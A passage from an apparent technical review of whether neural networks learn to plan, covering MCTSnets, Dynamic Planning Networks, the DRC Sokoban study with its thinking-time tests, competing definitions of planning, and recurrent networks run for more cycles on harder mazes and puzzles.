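The error-prone model that ruined the simpler search in the same study did not hurt this agent's performance. Weber and colleagues infer that the agent learned to ignore the later frames of each simulation, where errors had built up. An agent may therefore simulate five steps and use only the first few.

### Tree search with trained parts: MCTSnets

In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) replaced each hand-written rule of Monte Carlo tree search with a small network. The search still uses an exact simulator of the game, and each internal cycle simulates one line of play.

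| Stage | Monte Carlo tree search | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for each position | Number of visits N and average value Q | A vector h |
| Selection of a simulated move | The move with the highest Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s, a)), which favours good moves and rarely tried ones | A policy network computes probabilities from h and draws a move |
| Evaluation of a new position | A value network gives one number | An embedding network gives the first h |
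| Back-up | The new result enters the average at each position on the path | A backup network changes h at each position on the path |
| Final recommendation | The most visited move | A readout network turns the root's h into move probabilities |

Each simulation starts at the current position. The policy network draws a move, the simulator returns the next position, and this continues until the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The embedding network evaluates the new position, and the backup network then works its way back to the root, updating each position on the path by the rule

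h ← h + g · f

where f is a proposed change and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the position's own vector, the next position's vector, the simulated move and its reward. The gate lets the network disregard an uninformative line of play. A simpler backup network without this structure became numerically unstable beyond 25 simulations.

Guez and colleagues generated training examples by running a conventional tree search on 250,000 levels, with about 2,000 simulations per move. The search solved about 92% of the levels. The researchers then trained MCTSnet to predict the moves the search had chosen. The examples specified which move to make in the real game, but not which lines of play to simulate.

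Training can trace an error back through the readout, backup and embedding networks, but not through the selection of simulated moves, because a move is either chosen or not and the choice can't be adjusted slightly. Guez and colleagues instead trained the policy network by trial and error, rewarding each simulation for reducing the error in the final prediction. If the error is 1.2 after the fourth simulation and 0.9 after the fifth, the fifth simulation's reward is 0.3 plus a discounted share of later improvements. Discounting helped because it is hard to tell which earlier simulation produced a later improvement.

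With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of Sokoban levels. Conventional tree search with a learned value function solved about 30% with the same number and needed about 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. A stronger version of the conventional search, which also had a learned policy, solved about 65%. As a control, Guez and colleagues trained an MCTSnet with a sham simulator that never changed the position or gave a reward. It did worse with the same amount of computation, so the real MCTSnet was using information from the simulated positions. A version that simulated random moves still performed reasonably well, so the choice of moves to simulate mattered less than one might expect.

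MCTSnets trained and tested with more simulations generally did better. Each network in the comparison trained with its own number of simulations, so the result doesn't show whether a trained network improves when it gets extra time. More simulations also mean more calls to an exact simulator, which the DRC doesn't have.

### Learning both: Dynamic Planning Networks

In *Dynamic Planning Networks*, Tasfi and Capretz (2018) had the network learn both its model and how to direct its search. An outer agent acts in the game, and an inner agent plans. In each internal cycle, the inner agent chooses a state to simulate from (the current simulated state, the one before it or the root) and an action to try. A learned model of the same type as TreeQN's then predicts the result. After T cycles, the outer agent receives a summary and makes a real move.

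In each cycle, the inner agent's reward is the value that the outer agent assigns to the new state plus the amount by which that state changes the outer agent's hidden activations. The second term encourages the inner agent to look for informative states, but an incorrect prediction can also change those activations a great deal.

On the box-pushing game that Farquhar and colleagues used, Tasfi and Capretz trained networks with one, two and three cycles (T = 1, 2 and 3), all with the same number of parameters. Three cycles gave the best score and the fastest learning. Two cycles did no better than one until late in training. With three cycles, the network had an average reward of 6.99, against 6.68 for ATreeC and 5.08 for a three-level TreeQN. It predicted 3 states per move, while the three-level TreeQN predicted 84.

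Tasfi and Capretz saw the trained agent sometimes try several actions from the root, which they compare to breadth-first search, and sometimes follow one line forwards, which they compare to depth-first search. Few other patterns are possible with only three cycles, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how the agent would search with more cycles. Better evidence that the choice of starting point mattered is that agents did worse when forced always to continue forwards, and worse still when forced always to restart from the root.

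### The case for built-in structure, and the case against

A network that already has the form of a suitable algorithm has less to learn. In a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues, a value iteration network solved 80% of 32 by 32 navigation maps after a million training steps, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead. Built-in structure also gives each cycle an intended meaning, which researchers can check in a value iteration network by drawing its value map after every cycle and seeing whether the values spread outwards from the goal.

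The disadvantage is that the designer may choose the wrong algorithm. In a navigation task, the state is the agent's position, so one value per square is enough. In Sokoban, the state also includes the position of every box. A level can therefore have millions of states, but a value map for the grid has only 100 entries. In the 2019 study, the value iteration network solved only 56% of Sokoban levels, even with an added encoder to help it adapt, while the DRC solved 99%.

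Loosening a network's planning structure can help even on tasks that suit it. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) reports that value iteration networks trained erratically and that their results depended on the random starting weights. Replacing the convolution and maximum with an LSTM update made training more stable, and the new networks often did better with far fewer cycles. They also generalised better from small training sets, where a built-in algorithm should have its greatest advantage. However, a cycle is no longer a round of value iteration, so researchers have to find out what it computes.

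### Why training may not use the loop as intended

Even in a network with the original structure, a cycle may not do what it was designed to do, because training rewards any use of the loop that improves the final output. When Farquhar and colleagues inspected their trained trees, they found that the values sometimes matched sensible reasoning about the game, but the agent frequently did not take the actions on the highest-scoring branches. Someone who treated the best branch as the agent's plan would often have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

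One reason is that different models can lead to the same decisions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if planning updates with either model give the same results. In such an update, a state's new value is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state. If two positions both have a value of 4, a model that predicts one instead of the other produces the same update as a correct model. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment, until only a perfect model remains, but training a network on one task imposes far fewer constraints than that.

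Sharing weights across levels of the tree also doesn't guarantee that a second cycle is a second step into the future. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the abstract states on different levels can occupy different parts of the state space. The same weights may then do different things on each level. The researchers tried to prevent such problems by adding a penalty whenever a predicted state differed from the encoding of the state that actually followed. This penalty didn't help, but a similar penalty on predicted rewards did.

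It is therefore hard even to say which of these networks contain a model. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) lists the value iteration network as needing no model, and TreeQN and the DRC as learning one from data. Yet the value iteration network has weights set aside for transitions, which the DRC lacks.

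The more general ideas behind these designs have lasted better than their planner-shaped structure. Of the 2026 designs described earlier, Ghugare and colleagues' network has a gated update, as MCTSnet did, and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's language models solve for a fixed point, as value iteration does. Neither has a map of action values or a search tree.

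## The 2019 Sokoban study: a general recurrent network that does better with time to think

Guez and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to plan without the hand-designed planning structure of a value iteration network or a search tree. They built the DRC from standard convolutional and LSTM components, so that training alone would determine what its cycles compute.

### From a picture of the board to a move

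A DRC(D,N) has D ConvLSTM layers and runs through them N times for every move. The DRC(3,3) did best in almost all of the study's games. In Sokoban, it works as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers, the encoder, shrink a picture of 80 by 80 pixels to a 10 by 10 grid. Each square of the grid corresponds to a square of the board and holds 32 numbers.
2. The first ConvLSTM layer combines the encoded board with its own state from the previous cycle. It then updates the 32 memory values and 32 output values that it keeps for every square.
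3. The second layer does the same, with the first layer's new output as an additional input, and the third layer builds on the second in the same way. Each layer has its own parameters and also receives the encoded board directly.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, with the same parameters and the same encoded board.
5. The third layer's output and the encoded board go to a final block with 256 hidden units, which receives all the squares at once. It produces a probability for each action and an estimate of the value.

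The state that the DRC(3,3) carries into the next move consists of 19,200 numbers, because three layers each keep 64 numbers on 100 squares.

Each layer updates its memory c by the usual LSTM rule. The output of layer d in cycle n is then:

h(d, n) = o ∘ tanh(c(d, n))

where o is the output gate. The layer computes its gates and the new content for its memory from the encoded board, its own previous output h(d, n−1) and the new output of the layer below, h(d−1, n). Its filters cover 3 by 3 squares, so information moves one square per layer.

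The first layer has no layer below it, so it receives the last layer's output from the previous cycle, h(0, n) = h(D, n−1). This top-down connection lets information climb the stack once per cycle instead of only once per move, which lengthens the longest chain of successive layers in a DRC(3,3) from D + N − 1 = 5 to D × N = 9. Nine layers are enough for information to cross the 8 by 8 playable area in a straight line, but not always to follow a winding corridor.

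Another shortcut, called pool-and-inject, sends information across the whole board at once. It takes the mean and maximum of each of a layer's 32 output channels over all squares. A learned linear map turns these 64 numbers into 32, which every square receives as extra input in the next cycle. These 32 numbers can indicate that a feature is present somewhere on the board, but little about where it is.

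When Guez and colleagues removed these additions one at a time, performance changed little. Without pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same score. Without the top-down connection, results varied more and the final score was slightly lower. Gates mattered more, since a version without any was unstable. A gated version without a separate memory cell used half as many parameters per module as the ConvLSTM and did nearly as well.

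The DRC(3,3) network is small. Taufeeque and colleagues, who rebuilt it, count 1.29 million parameters. About 820,000 of these connect the final grid to the 256 hidden units, and each ConvLSTM layer has about 149,000. Guez and colleagues had published a count of 2.04 million, but later confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that some of their published counts were typographical errors.

### Training

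Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with an actor-critic method, in which a value estimate (the critic) helps improve a policy (the actor). 200 copies of the agent played in parallel. The network learned from the rewards and its own value estimates, and standard extra terms in the training objective kept its choices varied and its outputs moderate. The training was model-free because the network received no reward for predicting the next board and had no simulator.

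The method traced errors back through 20 moves, which is 60 cycles in a DRC(3,3). Training could therefore directly strengthen a computation that helped only several moves later. A network that reset its state after every move couldn't learn to prepare later moves in this way.

### Three tests of behaviour

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by an agent's behaviour, whatever its inner workings. They tested three properties that they expected of an agent that plans:

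- It should generalise to new situations. A simple function approximator will struggle to predict values accurately for an enormous range of positions, while a planner can work out a prediction for the position in front of it.
- It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position.
- It should make good use of extra thinking time.

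For the first test, they compared the DRC(3,3) with other networks on new levels from the unfiltered set:

| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion training steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| Residual network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent, 15-step simulations | 21% | 83% |
| LSTM(3,3) with a flat state | 5% | 74% |
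| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

The imagination-augmented agent did worse here than in the study by Weber and colleagues, where it solved over 90% of levels. Guez and colleagues think this is because the agent overfit to a fixed set of training levels and because they trained its model alongside the agent instead of beforehand.

The residual network carries nothing over from one move to the next, yet it solved 96% of the levels. A high score on unfiltered levels is therefore weak evidence that a network builds up a computation over time. The DRC stands out more clearly for how fast it learned, since no other network had solved more than 25% of levels after 20 million steps. Much of its advantage seems to come from keeping the layout of the board. The LSTM(3,3) also had three layers and three cycles per move, but it stored its state as a flat list and solved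 only 74% of levels.

The DRC's lead was less consistent in other games. In Boxworld, a game about opening coloured boxes with single-use keys, it solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps, compared with about 50% for the best residual network, but several methods eventually solved nearly all the levels. The DRC(3,3) set new records on three of five Atari games, but it clearly beat flat LSTMs on only two.

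### Fewer levels and more boxes

To test how much data the DRC needs, Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels. They measured the generalisation gap, the share of training levels a network solves minus the share of new levels it solves. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the DRC(1,1).

This was surprising because one might expect the network with more parameters to memorise more. The larger network may have done better because it happened to find better strategies by trial and error. To check this, Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves. On small training sets the two had similar training errors, but the DRC(3,3) still did better on new levels.

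A general procedure for solving levels would produce a small gap, since it would work equally well on levels the network hadn't seen. But the DRC(3,3) has both more layers and more cycles than the DRC(1,1), and does about three times as much computation, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference helped.

Guez and colleagues also took networks trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, in a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. Both networks apply the same filters around every box, so this weight sharing alone doesn't explain why the DRC(3,3) lost so little.

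For comparison, Guez and colleagues cite Weber and colleagues' imagination-augmented agent, whose success rate fell from 87% with four boxes to 53% with seven. Weber and colleagues' standard network fell from 60% to 23%, losing slightly more points and a larger share of its successes. The imagination-augmented agent simulates future moves, so an agent can look ahead and still do badly on this test. The DRC's result is therefore impressive but not a specific sign of planning.

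### Extra time before the first move

The test of thinking time is more direct because it leaves the trained network unchanged. Guez and colleagues took networks they had trained on unfiltered levels and, for up to ten steps at the start of each level, replaced each action the network chose with a "no-op", an action with no effect. During these thinking steps, the network received the same board and updated its state as usual. It then played normally. For a DRC(3,3), ten thinking steps add 30 cycles before the first move.

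They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. Extra steps raised the share of levels solved by about 5 percentage points, or about 250 more levels per network. That gain is too large to be due to chance in which levels they picked. Taufeeque and colleagues later found a similar gain of 4.7 points when they gave their own DRC(3,3) six thinking steps.

A fully connected LSTM with one layer and one cycle per move did not improve with extra steps before its first move, so delaying the first move doesn't automatically help a recurrent network. However, the comparison doesn't show which property a network needs to benefit, because this LSTM differed from the DRC in more than one way. It had a flat state and was probably a much weaker player, since even the larger LSTM(3,3) solved only 74% of unfiltered levels.

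The DRC could use extra thinking steps to solve more levels, but the discount factor gave it little reason to learn to wait before its first move on every level. Guez and colleagues used γ = 0.97, so six idle steps multiply all later rewards by 0.97⁶, or about 0.83. If an agent has a 70% chance of finishing a level and we count only the reward for finishing, waiting six steps is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to more than 84%. A gain of 5 points is far too small.

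Guez and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a scalable strategy, computed and refined through a series of identical steps. They called this "one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm". In their discussion they went further and suggested that the networks learn an algorithm for approximate planning tailored to the game.

The evidence mostly supports the first conclusion, although "scalable" is a strong word for a gain of 5 points over at most ten steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the success rate fell slightly with more than 16 steps. The second conclusion needs more support, because the test shows that the network makes better decisions after processing the same board for longer, but not what the network's state contains. A planner should pass all three tests, but a network that improves its answer in some other way might pass them too.

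### Stacking layers or repeating them

If repeated cycles are what make the DRC good at Sokoban, a network with more cycles per move should have an advantage. Guez and colleagues compared three networks that each apply nine ConvLSTM layers before every move:

| Network | Different layers | Cycles per move | Parameters in the ConvLSTM layers (approximate) | Result on unfiltered levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
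| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 1,340,000 | Slower to learn at first, similar final score to DRC(3,3) |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 450,000 | 99% solved |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 150,000 | Less effective than the other two |

The parameter figures assume that every layer is as large as in the network of Taufeeque and colleagues.

Repeating a single layer nine times was the worst choice. When Guez and colleagues trained the networks on medium levels, the DRC(9,1), which has no repeats, again learned more slowly at first than the DRC(3,3), which runs three cycles per move. But after a billion steps, the DRC(9,1) solved 94% of new medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the DRC(3,3).

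Guez and colleagues also tested this DRC(9,1) on the hard levels, and it solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took ten hours. Explicit search was therefore still the better method when time allowed, even with a weaker network.

Guez and colleagues infer from their experiments that both capacity and iteration drive performance. The DRC(9,1) has about three times as many parameters in its ConvLSTM layers as the DRC(3,3), which may account for its better score on medium levels. But it still iterates, because it carries its state from move to move and applies the same nine layers to it each time. Over ten moves, it runs ten cycles.

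Later results suggest that this carried-over state matters more than the number of cycles within a move. Bush and colleagues gave five thinking steps to a DRC(9,1) and a DRC(1,9), each trained for 100 million steps. This added 45 sequential layers of computation to each network. The DRC(9,1) solved an extra 5.3% of medium levels, while the DRC(1,9), whose training involved more repetition, solved only an extra 0.8%.

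Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, tested the role of the carried-over state separately. Their Sokoban networks made a single pass through their layers per move. The researchers kept the computation per move roughly constant and varied how they split it between successive layers and parallel modules within each layer. They trained every design with and without a state carried over between moves.

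Networks that carried their state over between moves stopped improving at two to four layers. Networks that didn't carry it over did worse even with more layers. They did best with eight layers on the smallest compute budget and were still improving at sixteen on the largest. Anokhin and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler networks without LSTM memory cells, where the two versions differed only in one connection that fed the last state back into the first layer. Computation from earlier moves can therefore replace some of the depth a network would otherwise need for each move. None of these networks repeated its layers within a move, so the experiment didn't measure how much such repeats would add.

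The DRC also runs the same number of cycles whether a position is easy or hard. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent that varies this number with the situation.

### The choice of medium levels

Guez and colleagues measured the gain from thinking time on medium levels, which they had selected with a network from the same family as the ones they tested. That network, a memoryless DRC(1,1), had failed each medium level ten times.

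Using harder levels made sense because the DRC(3,3) already solved 99% of unfiltered levels, where extra time could have added at most one percentage point. Selecting harder levels can't have produced the DRC(3,3)'s gain by itself, because Guez and colleagues compared the same networks on the same levels with and without thinking steps.

The selection does affect how to interpret the size of the gain. The filter network solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so at most about one ordinary level in twenty would have qualified for the medium set. Solving another 5% of those levels would raise the score on ordinary levels by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

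A more serious problem is that any network that accumulates useful information over several cycles has a good chance of improving on such levels, whether or not it compares plans. This is clearest for the DRC(1,1), which also improved with thinking steps in the 2019 study. Its state is blank at the start of a level, so it normally chooses its first move after a single pass through one layer, as the filter network did. Thinking steps give it more passes before that move, so it would probably improve on levels that defeated the filter network even if it did nothing that resembles planning.

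Selecting levels by a property of the puzzle itself would avoid this circularity. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the levels their DRC(3,3) solved only with extra thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. A network that plans would show this pattern, because longer plans take longer to work out, but so would the maze-marking rule, which needs one more cycle for every extra step of the route.

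## What it means to say that a network plans

Whether a gain from thinking time is evidence of planning depends on what counts as planning. Researchers have used four relevant definitions. Some concern how a system chooses its moves, and one concerns only its behavior.

### Deliberation with a model

In reinforcement learning, planning classically means any computation that takes a model of the environment as input and produces or improves a policy. In background planning, an agent uses simulated experience to improve its policy in general, long before it reaches the situations where it will use that policy. In decision-time planning, the agent starts computing when it reaches a position and finishes by choosing a move for that position. Only decision-time planning is relevant to the DRC's thinking steps, because they happen after training has fixed the weights.

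Planning does not have to produce good results to meet this definition. A program that searches with a poor model still plans, but badly. An agent can also show foresight with little planning. A tic-tac-toe program that has learned a value for every position can set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, even though it only compares positions one move ahead.

The definition is awkward to apply to the DRC. The DRC can plan in this sense only if it has learned a model, and the definition includes no way to recognise a learned model inside a network.

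### Planning as behaviour

Guez and colleagues objected that such definitions emphasise a mechanism, explicit look-ahead, over its effect, foresight. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to copy a planner almost perfectly. They instead judged planning by behaviour alone, using their three tests of generalisation, data efficiency and thinking time.

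The thought experiment is persuasive if only the agent's moves matter. An opponent has to prepare for the same moves whether playing against the copy or the planner. But the copy matches the planner only in the kinds of situation it was trained on. If the rules of Sokoban changed so that the player could also pull boxes, a programmer could correct the planner's model and the planner would use the new rules at once, while the copy would need new training.

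The copy also raises a problem for the three behavioural tests. If it is a feedforward network, it does the same computation each time it is given the board, so unlike the planner it copies, it gains nothing from thinking steps. It therefore fails one of the tests that Guez and colleagues chose, even though the thought experiment suggests that it plans.

### Forming, evaluating and following plans

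Bush and colleagues define plans as sequences of possible future actions. In their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. As in the classical definition, the agent must consider consequences, but it can predict them by any method and doesn't need an explicit model. They argue that other fields define planning in much the same way. Classical AI treats it as a search for actions that lead to a goal, and a definition from neuroscience describes it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

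Each condition excludes a different case. A network that reacts to one position at a time forms no plan. A chess program that plays a memorised opening follows a plan without evaluating it. A network might also work out a good plan that has no effect on its moves.

Evaluation is the hardest of the three to establish. Bush and colleagues treat signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. But a plan can also change because information about a distant wall reached that part of the network late and overwrote the route. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the network dropped the plan because of where it led.

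### Plans and search as separate properties

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Guez and colleagues never made precise what it meant for the DRC to plan. In their 2024 study, they separate having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" its plan if some simple model m, such as a logistic regression, meets two conditions:

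- Prediction: aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) on average for k > t, where zₜ is the network's present state, sₖ is a possible future state of the environment and aₖ is the agent's action there.
- Causality: editing zₜ changes the plan that m reads, and the agent's later actions change to match.

Because m also receives the future state, the plan can consist of instructions tied to places, such as "when a box is on this square, push it right", rather than an ordered list of moves. The model m has to be simple because a powerful one could solve the puzzle itself from the picture of the board in zₜ. Bush and colleagues guard against a similar problem by comparing their probes with probes that see only the board.

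Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" to mean generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A search may rely on heuristics and an incomplete model, but it has to represent the competing plans.

A causally represented plan is a fairly weak requirement. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a language model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, even though counting requires no planning, so they conclude that claims of planning need causal evidence. But a counter could also meet the causality condition of Taufeeque and colleagues. If we change its stored number from 6 to 16, every later output rises by 10, as m predicts.

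Hanna and Ameisen also require that the representation of a future output cause the model to produce earlier outputs that prepare for it, which excludes the counter. They tested this in Qwen-3, a family of open language models, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". When they switched off the internal features for the planned word, the models became less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. In Sokoban, a comparable case would be a network that moves one box aside because its plan includes pushing another box through the gap later.

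### The definitions applied to hard cases

The maze-marking rule determines only whether a route exists. If every square also stores the number of the cycle in which it was marked, with 0 for the goal, the rule produces the distances that Pang and Werbos wanted from their network. An agent can then follow decreasing numbers to the goal. The table below includes both versions.

The feedforward network in the table has learned to copy the moves of a tree search. The tree search in the last row has a correct model, but its evaluation function gives every position the same score. It picks at random among tied plans and runs a new search before every move.

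| Case | Deliberates with a model | Behaves like a planner | Forms, evaluates and follows plans | Causally represents a plan | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze marking | No | Yes, if answering counts as acting | No | No | No |
| Maze marking with stored numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Huge lookup table of optimal moves | No | Only in part | No | No | No |
| Feedforward copy of a tree search | Only if it has learned a model | Only in part | Depends on what is inside | Depends on what is inside | Depends on what is inside |
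| Network with one plan that it never compares with another | Only if it uses a model to make the plan | Depends on its results | Only if it predicts where the plan leads | Yes, if the plan drives its moves | No |
| Tree search with a useless evaluation function | Yes | No | In form only | No | In form only |

The plain marking rule does well on all three behavioural tests because it works on any maze, leaves very little to learn and benefits from more cycles. It fails the other definitions because the marks don't show which way to go. Storing one number per square changes most of the verdicts. The rule that produces the numbers contains a simple model in which the agent can step between neighbouring free squares.

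It is less clear whether the version with stored numbers searches. At a fork where the right square holds a 3 and the left square holds a 5, the agent goes right. It has therefore compared the best continuation on each side, but it never represented either route as a sequence of moves. This is search if a number that summarises a route counts as a representation of it.

The lookup table does no computation that extra time could improve. If a tree search filled in its entries, that search was background planning, and the agent that reads the table only uses the results.

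A network with a single plan can still plan in the sense of Bush and colleagues, provided it checks where the plan leads and repairs the plan when it fails. Some classical AI methods work this way, transforming one whole plan into another instead of exploring positions. It is also hard to show that a network never compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that conflicting paths in the DRC suppress each other until the stronger one remains, and we could easily miss this competition if we read only the finished plan.

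The tree search with the useless evaluation function predicts consequences correctly, but its choices don't depend on them. It also has no causally represented plan, because the line it picks before one move is a poor predictor of the line it picks before the next. A system can therefore go through the steps of a search without having a stable plan, and the reverse is possible for a network.

### The objection from lookup tables

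The lookup table in the comparison fails the test of extra time, but a larger table could pass it if it had an entry for every possible history of observations, including how many times in a row the same board has appeared. Its maker could enter poor moves for histories with no thinking steps and good moves for histories with six. Since such a table can reproduce any behaviour of limited length, a purely behavioural definition can't exclude lookup tables in principle.

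Guez and colleagues reply that, in practice, their games have too many possible layouts for a network to memorise the right action for each. We can roughly estimate the number for Sokoban, because Weber and colleagues measured a repeat rate below 0.7% among 40 million levels. If we draw n levels at random from M equally likely ones, about n/(2M) of the draws will be repeats, so this rate implies at least about 2.9 billion different levels. That is about 2,200 levels for every parameter of the DRC(3,3), and each level contains many positions. A network that solves 99% of new levels therefore can't be looking up its actions in a table of whole boards.

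This reply rules out lookup tables but not rules of thumb. A rule such as "never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" applies to billions of levels and takes up little space. A network might combine thousands of such rules, each tied to a small pattern on the board, and generalise well without working out any sequence of moves.

Two language models can both finish a rhyming couplet, one by planning and the other by improvising. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. By their definition, a model plans if an internal feature encodes a later word, and suppressing that feature early on removes the later word and changes both the next word and at least one word in between.

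Earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which also produced a rhyme. But its features for the rhyming word affected the output only at the last word, so Nainani and colleagues classified this as improvisation. Checking only whether the lines rhymed would not have revealed this difference between the models.

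### The objection from unfamiliar forms of planning

Definitions based on mechanism have the opposite weakness, because researchers who look for a kind of planning they already know may miss another kind. If planning requires an explicit model and a search tree, the DRC doesn't plan, whatever it has learned, because its architecture includes neither.

Bush and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They tested whether the DRC stores its plan as a schedule, with one action for each of the next ten steps. Probes with 10,240 parameters, which received a layer's whole state, did only slightly better than probes that were given the board. Probes with 160 parameters did far better when they received one square at a time and predicted what would happen there, but not when. Researchers who expected a schedule would have concluded that the network had no plan.

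We can define planning without tying it to a particular algorithm by describing prediction and evaluation by their roles. Part of a network's state predicts the consequences of an action if it matches what would happen if the agent took that action, even when the agent rejects the action. The network evaluates a plan if changing such a prediction changes whether the network keeps the plan. These descriptions apply to a search tree, a grid of numbers or a format nobody has seen before. They exclude the tree search that gives every position the same score, because changing its predictions wouldn't affect its choices.

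This reply answers the objection in principle, but prediction is sometimes hard to distinguish from habit. A network may mark a push as bad without representing the stuck box that would result. It may have computed that label for the current level, or it may have learned in training to attach the label to a familiar pattern. Levels in which a push fails only because of an unusual arrangement elsewhere on the board can help to separate the two, since no familiar pattern near the box shows that the push is bad.

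A failed test is also only weak evidence that a network doesn't plan. Nainani and colleagues say their definitions aren't exhaustive, and they label some cases "can't say", such as when an edit turns the output into nonsense, because the damage might have nothing to do with a plan.

### Four claims that extra compute might support

"The network plans" can therefore stand for several claims that need different evidence. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks up the findings of Bush and colleagues in a similar way, with separate entries for refining a plan over cycles, revising a poor route and extending several partial plans in parallel. For gains from extra compute, four claims matter, and they become progressively harder to establish:

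1. Iterative refinement means that the network's answers improve on average over its cycles while its weights and input stay fixed. Comparing the same network on the same levels with and without extra cycles is enough to show this, as the thinking-time test of 2019 did.
2. A represented plan is a sequence of future actions that a simple probe can read from the network's state more accurately than from the board, and that changes the agent's actions when researchers edit it. Reading it is not enough. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that language models can have representations that would suit planning without using them causally. To explain a gain from compute, the plan would also have to improve during the extra cycles. If researchers held the plan at its early version while the rest of the network kept running, most of the gain should disappear.
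3. Prediction of consequences means that the network works out where a plan would lead and keeps or changes the plan accordingly. Extra cycles should then help most on levels where the network's early plan would fail. Editing only the predicted outcome, for instance so that a free square counts as blocked, should make the network revise its plan.
4. Search means that the network represents at least two competing plans, or parts of plans, and chooses between them by the value of their predicted outcomes. If it considers them one after another, the time it needs should grow with the number of plausible alternatives. The marking rule, by contrast, takes as many cycles as the shortest route has steps, however many dead ends the maze contains. A network that considers its alternatives in parallel might not need extra time either, so timing alone can't rule search out. A more direct test is to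 raise the value of the losing plan and see whether the network switches to it.

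## Running more cycles than in training: mazes, graphs and puzzles

Guez and colleagues gave the DRC at most ten thinking steps, on boards the same size as those in training. A stronger test is to train a network on small problems with few cycles, then give it larger problems and more cycles. The network can't solve the larger problems using patterns that cover a whole small one, and a computation that works only at a certain cycle will fail when the layers repeat many more times than in training. Success is good evidence that the network has learned a repeatable procedure, though not that the procedure is planning. The test would also work with large Sokoban levels, but researchers developed it on tasks whose correct answers are easier to compute.

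### From small problems to larger ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) used three tasks. The first is prefix sums. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The input 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Changing the first input bit changes every output bit, so information has to travel the length of the string. In the second task, the network receives a picture of a maze and marks the shortest route. In the third, it receives a chess position and marks the squares where the best move starts and ends.

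A year later, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, kept the tasks but made the test problems much harder:

| Task | Training | Test in 2021 | Test in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 40 and 44 bits | 512 bits |
| Mazes | 9 by 9 pixels | 13 by 13 | 59 by 59 and 201 by 201 |
| Chess puzzles | The 600,000 easiest | 100,000 harder ones | Harder ones, up to rank 1.1 million |

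The 2021 networks repeated a block of four layers. At a depth of 44 layers, they solved 31% of the 40-bit strings, compared with 25% for feedforward networks with separate weights for each layer. With extra cycles, the recurrent networks solved more than 90%. On the larger mazes, networks trained with 20 cycles solved about half, and five more cycles raised this to over 70%. The gains in chess were modest. Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked the chess puzzles by how often people failed them, which they acknowledge may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

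Extra cycles also let each output draw on a wider stretch of the input, which alone might explain the gain. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a 68-layer feedforward network whose outputs could draw on as much of the input as the recurrent network's could after 16 cycles. It did far worse than the recurrent network. Even feedforward networks with 132 to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings, so drawing on a wide stretch of the input is necessary for long strings but not enough to solve them reliably.

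These results depended on stopping at the right time. For each problem, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the answer from the cycle in which the network was most confident. In one maze, the network had the correct route for two cycles and then got a few pixels wrong.

### Overthinking and two remedies

Bansal and colleagues called this kind of deterioration "overthinking" and proposed two remedies. The first, which they called recall, feeds the problem back in at every cycle, so the network can restore details of the maze that its state has lost. The 2021 networks received the problem only once and could not recover those details.

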